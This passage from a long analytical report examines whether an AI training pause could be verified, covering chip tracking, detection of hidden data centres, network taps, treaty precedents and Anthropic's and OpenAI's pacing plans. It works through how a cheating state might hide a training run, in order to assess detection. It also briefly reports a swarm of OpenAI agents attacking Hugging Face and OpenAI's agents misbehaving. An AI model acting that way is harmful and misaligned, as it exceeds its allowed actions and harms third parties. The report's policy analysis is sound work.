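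10^27 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 290,000 chips.

Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of servers, networking and cooling. The whole run draws about 400 megawatts, the output of a mid-sized power station.

Newer chips make the project smaller. Each chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, does about 2.5 times as much useful work as an H100 and draws roughly two kilowatts. A patient cheat could also use fewer chips for longer, or wait for algorithms that reach the same result with less computation.

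| Secret run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations, H100s, 100 days | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 10^27 operations, Blackwells, 100 days | 116,000 | 230 MW |
| 10^27 operations, Blackwells, one year | 32,000 | 63 MW |
| 10^26 operations, Blackwells, one year | 3,200 | 6 MW |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Only the last project in the table is smaller than that, and it requires algorithms ten times as efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. It could come sooner because AI now does part of the research on algorithms, but a ban on that research would delay it.

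The table probably makes cheating in China look easier than it would be. Anthropic's head of national security told the Senate in 2025 that China's best chips were about a quarter as capable as the best American ones. If that is still true, a 100-day run would need about 460,000 Chinese chips. A small run would also be of little use unless it produced a better model than those everyone already has.

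### Getting the chips

A cheat would first need advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. China's own chipmakers are known, but inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count their output.

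A chip can also prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a key that no other chip holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within five milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres from the server. A cheat could disconnect the chip, but inspectors would then have a reason to visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where chips are, who uses them and what for, all of which could be in place within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for American export controls but think the checks could also help monitor an international agreement.

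Existing chips are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without identifying the owner. Smaller firms are presumably using most of the 4.5 million for ordinary work, but 6 percent of the 4.5 million would be enough for the H100 run.

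A government that planned to cheat would do best to set chips aside before it signed. If the agreement controlled all new production, inspectors would have to find this stockpile only once, and the government could not replace its chips as they failed or became obsolete. But a stockpile that inspectors missed in their first search could support a breach for several years.

### Housing and powering them

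Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it most clearly distinguishes them from other large buildings on satellite images. Utilities know who buys hundreds of megawatts, and a cheat that generates its own power has to hide the generators. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and found 33 gas turbines running, though the company had applied for permits for 15.

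The Memphis site also shows how little warning there might be. xAI filled a disused appliance factory with 100,000 chips in about four months. An analyst looking for new construction could have missed it, at least until the turbines arrived.

A cheat could divide the work among many small sites. Engineers have traditionally kept a training run in one place because its chips exchange so much data, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), assumes that training across distant sites will soon be nearly as efficient. The 400-megawatt run could then be split among 80 sites of five megawatts each, all below the satellites' limit.

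Dispersal increases the risk of discovery, because every site needs staff, equipment and a connection to the others. Suppose each site had an independent 3 percent chance of discovery within a year, a figure invented for illustration. Inspectors would then have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one of the 80 sites. The year-long Blackwell run would need only 13 sites, which would reduce the chance to 33 percent. This suggests that dispersal works poorly for hiding a very large project but well for hiding one that is already fairly small.

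### Watching what the chips do

Perhaps the best place to hide a training run is a known data centre. A pause in the usual sense would let companies keep running existing models for customers, so hundreds of thousands of chips would stay in legal use. Satellite images can't show whether those chips are running existing models or training a new one.

On-site inspectors would do better, though people disagree about how much. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to hardware, records and employees could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. Both claims can be true if the inspectors rely on employees and records, but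 then a government willing to coach its employees and forge its records has a good chance of deceiving them.

The most promising tools compare what a data centre's operator says it did with physical evidence:

1. The operator declares which programs and data each chip worked on.
2. Devices on the cables between chips, called *network taps*, record a fingerprint of the traffic.
3. Inspectors choose some of the declared work at random and rerun it on computers that both sides trust.
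4. If the results don't match the fingerprints, the declaration was false.

Random checks can expose cheating even when inspectors rerun only a small sample of the work. If the operator has falsified the record for 5 percent of the hours its chips worked, inspectors who rerun 60 chip-hours chosen at random from the full record have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

Inspectors could instead measure a site's electricity use, estimate how much computation it should have produced, and check whether the declared work matches. Power meters alone would not be enough at the largest sites, where even a small error in the estimate could leave a lot of computation unaccounted for. A one-gigawatt data centre holds about half a million Blackwell chips. If inspectors could estimate its work only to within 5 percent, a cheat could use the equivalent of 25,000 chips undetected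 and complete 10^27 operations in about 15 months.

Chips could also keep a secure record of their own activity. In the RAND-led report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But China has little reason to trust an American company's security features, and the United States has little reason to trust Huawei's. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design meant to avoid this problem by controlling what information enters and leaves a group of chips, so that neither side has to trust the chips.

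### Using the result, and keeping people quiet

A secretly trained model gives its owner no advantage until somebody uses it. If a company sells it, or a military hacks with it, outsiders may notice abilities that the declared models lack. A cheat could avoid that by using the model only for research, but its declared models might then improve suspiciously fast. By then the cheat would already have trained the model, so the evidence would mainly help others decide how to respond.

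People who know about the project can reveal it much earlier. If each participant has a 0.2 percent chance each year of telling an outsider, a project of 1,000 people has an 86 percent chance of leaking within a year, and a project of 50 has about a 10 percent chance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests raising the odds of a leak by offering whistleblowers rewards, as well as asylum for them and their families. The model for the rewards is an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

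The odds would be lower in a state that punishes informants severely. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, follow payments or recruit someone inside, but their evidence is hard to show to other countries without revealing how they got it. A government that accuses a rival on secret evidence may therefore fail to persuade anyone, even if it is right.

### What is ready, and what each side would have to reveal

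Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle detect a breach by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. The table shows how ready they think each layer is and what the inspected country would have to expose.

| Layer | Readiness | What the inspected country exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Some exist, but serious security problems remain | A record of what its chips run |
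| Network taps | Could fit existing chips, but need development | Traffic between chips, which may include the model itself |
| Power meters and reruns | Need sensors, trusted computers and new methods | Power use, plus code and data for the sampled work |
| Whistleblower schemes | Usable now | Whatever its employees report |
| Interviews | Simple, with precedents | Employees' names and knowledge |
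| National intelligence | In use now | Nothing voluntarily |

The verification methods available today depend on people, and Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. They expect cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Their estimate already assumes conditions that make verification harder, namely rapid algorithmic progress and easy distributed training.

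Some of that work has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a trial by the engineering firm Amodo of network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Amodo sells its engineering, so it has an interest in being optimistic, and a trial on one rack doesn't show that the methods would work in a hostile government's largest data centre.

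A pause could begin before these tools are ready if governments accepted a much cruder version. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down. The better tools "are what would let data centers turn back on". Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about facilities that inspectors cannot check in any other way. Inspectors can easily confirm that a building is drawing no power.

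This is a serious difficulty for the usual proposal, which promises that people will keep the AI services they already have. As of late 2026, a pause cannot be both strictly verifiable and painless. The Washington think tank IFP wants the US government to help build a fully verifiable data centre and to use its dialogue with China to prepare checks jointly. These steps would make it easier to verify a pause without cutting off existing services.

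On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It first draws on lessons from past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could work together on verification, then examines how to turn a goal into a concrete claim that inspectors can check. For example, the goal "We will not build dangerous AI" could become the claim "This data centre ran only these three models in March", which an inspector could show to be false.

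Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the methods above, an inspector's visit fits best under oversight, a rerun of declared work under proof, and a network tap under infrastructure. They write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity", and arrangements that both countries could accept will need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. They also recommend research on verification that both sides can trust, which matters because neither would want to rely on devices that only the other had examined.

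The paper commits neither government to anything. But Chinese researchers are helping to design verification, which makes it harder to describe as an American demand. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, makes a similar argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, noting that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

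That kind of proof is important because inspections can expose secrets. A visitor with full access to a data centre could copy a model worth billions of dollars or learn what an army uses it for. In 1999, for example, US officials acknowledged that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections to spy on Iraq. With the techniques Lawfare describes, one country could run an agreed program on its private data and show only the result, while the other country confirmed that the right program had run on the right data. Recent Nvidia chips can do something like this for less sensitive work, but the Oxford initiative says protecting the most sensitive computations would require serious investment in data centre security.

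### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 operations and monitors training above 10^22. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, and switch off any chips if inspectors could not establish what they were doing. Factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track their output.

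The training limit is a thousandth of the computation used by the secret run in the first calculation. About 80 H100s could reach it in a year while drawing some 110 kilowatts, roughly as much as a supermarket. No satellite will find a cluster that small, so the draft depends on a nearly complete register of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, including MIRI's, and found that the proposals concentrate on preventing cheating inside monitored facilities and do less to find hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of any agreement to fail as breaches require less computation.

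MIRI sets the limit so low partly to allow for better algorithms, and the draft also restricts research into them. Such research can be very hard to detect. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, came from work that needed fewer than eight H100 chips, according to a study Scher cites. Scher considers groups of chips that small effectively undetectable.

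Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to check a research ban therefore relies heavily on monitoring people. Perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance the frontier, and many of their best ideas still need to be tested in large experiments. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency that takes a little over two years would take more than twenty, even with 10 percent of the effort. But AI systems may soon do most of the research, and a government can copy them without persuading any scientists to break the law.

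### Progress without a large training run

Even a perfect ban on large training runs would leave other ways to improve AI. One is reinforcement learning, in which most of the chips generate trial answers, and this looks very much like serving customers. These chips also exchange less data than chips in ordinary training, so a cheat can spread them more widely. A network tap might reveal that developers are sending out a changed model after each round of trials, but a power meter probably would not.

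A developer can also leave the model unchanged and give it more computing time, or run thousands of copies together on one task. Neither method involves training, so an agreement limited to training would permit both. To stop this, negotiators would have to limit how much computing power any user could devote to a task, and inspectors would need to know far more about what customers do.

These gaps are a stronger argument against a long pause than against a short one. A six-month agreement can tolerate some progress through ordinary use, because the parties start with similar methods and have little time to exploit the gaps. Over ten years, a country that found a better way to use existing models might gain more than it would have by cheating.

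### Do states always cheat?

Critics of verification have one very good historical example in the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union helped to draft. The treaty came into force in March 1975 and banned the development and production of germ weapons, but it provided for no inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

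By then the Soviet Union had already set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed biological weapons and came to employ some 30,000 people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior insider to reveal the scale of the programme, defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

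Biopreparat gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret project. It had one senior defector in about fifteen years, which, given its size, is one for every few hundred thousand person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project of 1,000 people would have well under a 1 percent chance of being exposed by an insider in any given year.

Cheating failed in the case of CFC-11, a refrigerant and foaming agent. Because the gas destroys the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to a worldwide ban on producing it by 2010. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, after 2012. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation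 Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers who openly admitted using the gas.

Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and seizures, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their level before the increase. Foreign scientists had detected the breach without entering the country. But it took them more than five years, and they never located the source of the remaining emissions, partly because much of the world has no suitable monitoring stations. The Chinese government also had little reason to protect the culprits, who were private firms breaking Chinese law to save money on foam. A secret AI programme would more likely belong to the government itself.

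The record on nuclear testing is more encouraging, because states had a strong motive to cheat and monitoring still became good enough to detect violations. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside their territory. They left out underground tests, largely because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

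In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify the treaty for sixteen years, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists thought the accusation was based on a mistake. The hard rock under the Soviet test site transmits shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were.

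The governments settled the question by measuring nuclear tests together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists took their instruments to a test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists took theirs to one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The results supported the seismologists. In 1990 the two countries added detailed inspection rules to the treaty, and it came into force that December. The international network that now monitors for nuclear tests, which will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, detected North Korea's first test in 2006 even though its yield was under one kiloton.

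German rearmament after the First World War is often described as exploiting a loophole. The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, but didn't mention rockets. The army became interested in rockets around 1930 and hired the young engineer Wernher von Braun in 1932. From September 1944 Germany fired about 3,000 of the resulting V-2 missiles, mainly at London and Antwerp.

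The rocket research broke no rule, so it is a better example of negotiators failing to foresee a technology than of cheating. Germany did cheat in other ways. It trained pilots at Lipetsk from 1925 and tank crews near Kazan from 1929, both in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed part of this military cooperation in December 1926, but Allied inspectors still left Germany the following month. When Hitler announced rearmament in 1935, the former allies protested and did little else. They had enough information to act but lacked the will to enforce the treaty.

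### How treaties perform on average

Four cases can't show how often treaties work. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022), Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 best. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the seas and security mostly didn't.

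Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve treaties' results outside trade and finance. That fits the German case and weakens the hope that transparency alone will sustain a pause. Inspectors can report a breach, but other countries still need a penalty they are willing to impose.

The finding is less damaging to a pause than the paper's title suggests. Hoffman and colleagues asked whether treaties achieved their aims, and a treaty can fall short without anyone cheating, for example because it demanded too little. Their average also covers many promises that governments make about their own citizens, such as to respect human rights, and other countries lose little when these are broken. A pause would directly affect each side's security, so each would have a strong reason to watch the other. The United States might also be able to enforce a pause in the way trade agreements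 are enforced, if it could withhold chips from China for cheating.

### Which precedent AI resembles

The cases differ most in whether the forbidden activity sent a signal across the border, whether foreigners could visit, and how long discovery took.

| Case | Signal abroad | Foreign inspection | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Almost none | None | 14 years to a senior defector |
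| CFC-11 in China | Gas in the air | None | More than 5 years |
| Nuclear tests | Shock waves | On site after 1990 | Minutes to hours |
| German pilot and tank training | Little | Until 1927, in Germany only | About 2 years for the first reports |

Outsiders can detect a new site that draws hundreds of megawatts by its heat and construction, much as they can detect a nuclear test. The evidence is less clear, though, because a data centre that trains a banned model looks the same from above as one that serves customers. Research on eight chips is much closer to germ weapons work, and so is a secret run inside an ordinary commercial data centre, which would have the same kind of civilian cover as Biopreparat. A party to the agreement could also rent data centres in a country outside it, much as Germany used training schools in Russia.

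AI also leaves less time to catch a cheat. The American lead is about eight months, so a monitoring system as slow as the one that caught the CFC-11 producers would act too late. In the repeated game described earlier, cooperation fails if a cheat can win before anyone responds. Inspectors might still have enough warning of a large new project, because its owner must get chips and power before training can start. They would have far less warning of a training run on chips that were already installed.

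The precedents support an agreement that bans activities other countries can see, as the test ban of 1963 did, and gives inspectors rapid access when something looks wrong. China could conceivably accept such access. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects parts of its civil nuclear industry, though China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which plants to open. But a formal right of access is not enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, with no right of refusal, and Scher notes that no member has ever used this power.

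The 1988 experiment is the easiest precedent to copy. The United States and the Soviet Union tested their instruments on each other's explosions two years before the treaty came into force, while both were still developing nuclear weapons. American and Chinese engineers could try network taps and reruns on the same terms, in one data centre in each country, without either government having to slow AI development first.

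## Whether companies would hold back if their competitors did not

American frontier AI companies could slow down together without waiting for a treaty with China, and since September 2026 several of their leaders have said they want to. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that stopped alone could lose its place to another American firm long before China caught up.

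### How companies differ from countries

The biggest difference between companies and countries is that companies are subject to a government. Nobody can order both the United States and China to stop, but Congress could order every American developer to stop on the same day, and a court could punish any that refused. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest starting with domestic rules and extending them to other countries later. They expect domestic rules to slow China too, because part of its progress depends on American models.

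Without a law, companies are harder to coordinate than two countries because there are more of them. Suppose each party to a voluntary slowdown has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its promise. Two parties will both keep it 81 percent of the time. Five parties, the number of companies that Public Citizen and its partners sued in November, will all keep it 59 percent of the time. Anton Leicht, in his exchange with Scott Singer, warns that if even one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk".

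Money and people also move between companies far more easily than between countries. A shareholder who thinks a company is too cautious can sell its shares and buy a competitor's the same day. An engineer who wants to train bigger models can change jobs and take years of experience to a competitor. But a reckless company can also lose staff to a more careful one.

So far investors have not punished caution. On 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model, the company's shares rose 15.9 percent, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, and the delay left the company's existing products on sale. A halt that lost Anthropic customers would be a harder test of investors' tolerance.

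Liability could restrain a company whatever its rivals do, since a firm that rushes would have to pay for the harm it causes. Amodei wants any new federal law to leave existing liability in place, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees. But Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is not enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up". A company cannot pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

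### Why no company wants to go first

In June 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, called for a way to let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause AI development together. Their reason, Quartz (2026) reported, was that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. They did not offer to stop alone. According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic reasoned that a laboratory that paused while its competitors continued would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world safer. It wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification.

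The next month, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed, including John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted to be able to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

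Fear of losing money is only part of the pressure. A company may also stay in the race because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrates this with a company that sees an 80 percent chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 60 percent if anyone else does. If the company has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, staying in the race gives

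(1/3 × 80) + (2/3 × 60) ≈ 67 percent,

compared with 60 percent if it leaves.

The sum leaves out the company's effect on its competitors. If its presence makes the others hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than seven percentage points, the company should leave after all. Every company can also easily use the same reasoning to justify staying. The managers of three rival firms may each believe that theirs is the safest, although at most one can be right, and all three will then stay in a race that they all consider dangerous. A government could break this deadlock more easily than any of the companies, because a rule that binds all three doesn't require them to agree about who is the most responsible.

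### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026 he favoured slowing down, though still not stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

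He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

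The first step was to let people observe the company, and Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its competitors did. The second step depends on other companies and the third on other governments, so the first was Amodei's only unconditional promise. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, both endorsed the essay. Altman also told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. But Leicht noted a few days after the essay appeared that the rest of the industry had engaged little with its details, and that not every frontier developer supported it. The companies still had to decide how to measure a slower pace, for example by the abilities of their models or by the share of their computing power they spent on developing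 new ones.

### Letting outsiders watch

Embedded evaluators are meant to check whether a company keeps its promises. Under Amodei's plan, they would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI alone, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

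The last of these measurements matters most for catching a company that only pretends to slow down. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's delay was real, or whether the company had just finished one round of training and would spend the six weeks on the next stage anyway. An evaluator who could see how the company used its computing power could tell. Such checks should be much easier between American companies than between the United States and China, because American employees can talk to reporters without risking prison and American courts can order a company to hand over its records.

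Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, doubts that evaluators will stay independent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that the threat of heavy fines backs them.

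Pay is another difficulty. Karpf often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. A salary similar to theirs will probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Amodei names METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, as a possible evaluator, but Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

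Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for similar steps across the industry. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't resolve Karpf's objection. A law could do so by requiring companies to give evaluators access, funding the evaluators through an industry-wide levy, and barring them for some years from working for the companies they inspect.

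METR published an estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company worried about its image might have preferred to keep that quiet, so the publication shows that an outside group can report uncomfortable facts while it depends on the company's invitation. Karpf worries about what happens when a report would prevent the company from launching a product.

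### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for slowing frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. For the speed limit, he suggests requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

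Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

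Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories across the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They argue that without shared rules cautious laboratories fall behind, and say OpenAI's halt in September came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

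Amodei, too, wants to block models that reach certain capabilities before safety has caught up. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project thinks such rules will fail for now, because nobody knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve the next step. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Companies would have much less room to argue about how many chips they had used than about whether their models were safe.

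### How much time one company can buy

The date on which somebody first builds a dangerous system depends on whoever is fastest. If the leading company stops, that date can slip only until the second company gets there. However long the leader waits, it therefore can't postpone the danger by more than its lead over the nearest rival that carries on. Amodei's own estimates of the gaps between developers give these limits:

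| Who holds back | Who could get there first instead | Longest possible postponement |
|---|---|---|
| The leading US company | Another US company | A few months |
| All US companies | A Chinese company | 6 to 12 months |
| All US and Chinese companies | A developer elsewhere | Its distance behind the leaders |

The limits are looser if the followers depend on the leader, as Chinese laboratories partly do. An American company that borrows its rivals' published methods also depends on those rivals, though less. Even so, Amodei hopes that slowing down will gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. That is more than any single company can provide, and at or beyond the upper end of what all the American companies could provide together.

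Anthropic's measures probably gain much less time than these limits allow. The forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay in pretraining and estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they suspect the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have discovered by then.

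The waiting periods have a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately analysed how long these periods would postpone superintelligence.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
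| 60 days (60 to 90 in the middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The first two columns of results are from Lifland and the last is from Gould and Bostock. The estimates are similar, but both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up research, so they don't confirm each other independently. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide, and that the longer wait would have this effect only if companies applied it to every small improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers lose little during a wait because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

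Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are so closely matched. That may be true commercially, since customers will get the next model later and might switch to a competitor's. But if the delay barely slows Anthropic's research, the company also loses very little of its technical lead. Anyone who dismisses the delay as useless for safety should therefore also doubt that it lets rivals get far ahead. Anthropic could lose at most six weeks, and on Lifland's estimate the real loss is much smaller.

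The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14 days. After the September essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. METR's finding lends this criticism some support, because a company improving its models at twice last year's rate could stop for half the year and still make as much progress as it did last year.

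These estimates measure only time. The transfer of more than 100 engineers may do more for safety than the delay, because it could speed up the work that the delay is meant to make time for. Nobody has published an estimate of that effect.

### Whether example pulls others along

Amodei's case for acting alone relies on what he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Staff who can change employers thus help to spread caution, although their mobility also hurts companies that fall behind. Amodei adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

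If he is right, one company's restraint can achieve more than its lead over its nearest rival would suggest, because the rival slows down too. Events since September offer some support. Altman and Musk backed the call for pacing. OpenAI published its private measurements of how its models had improved, although competitors could learn from them, and twelve days later Anthropic published its own "in kind". Both companies also announced plans on the same day in November.

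These are mostly endorsements and disclosures, which cost a company much less than leaving its chips idle. OpenAI did stop training in September, but after its own agents had misbehaved, not because Anthropic had set an example. The strongest evidence for the Race to the Top would be a rival that adopted Anthropic's waiting period or delayed its own training run without first having an accident.

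Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the trade-off is a bad one, because Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and even the most responsible standard on offer is "woefully inadequate". Amodei says in a footnote that a company that isn't in front can still set an example, though less powerfully. If Anthropic would lose only a little influence by falling somewhat behind, the argument that it must stay at the frontier to make others safer is weaker.

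### Perplexity as a speed limit

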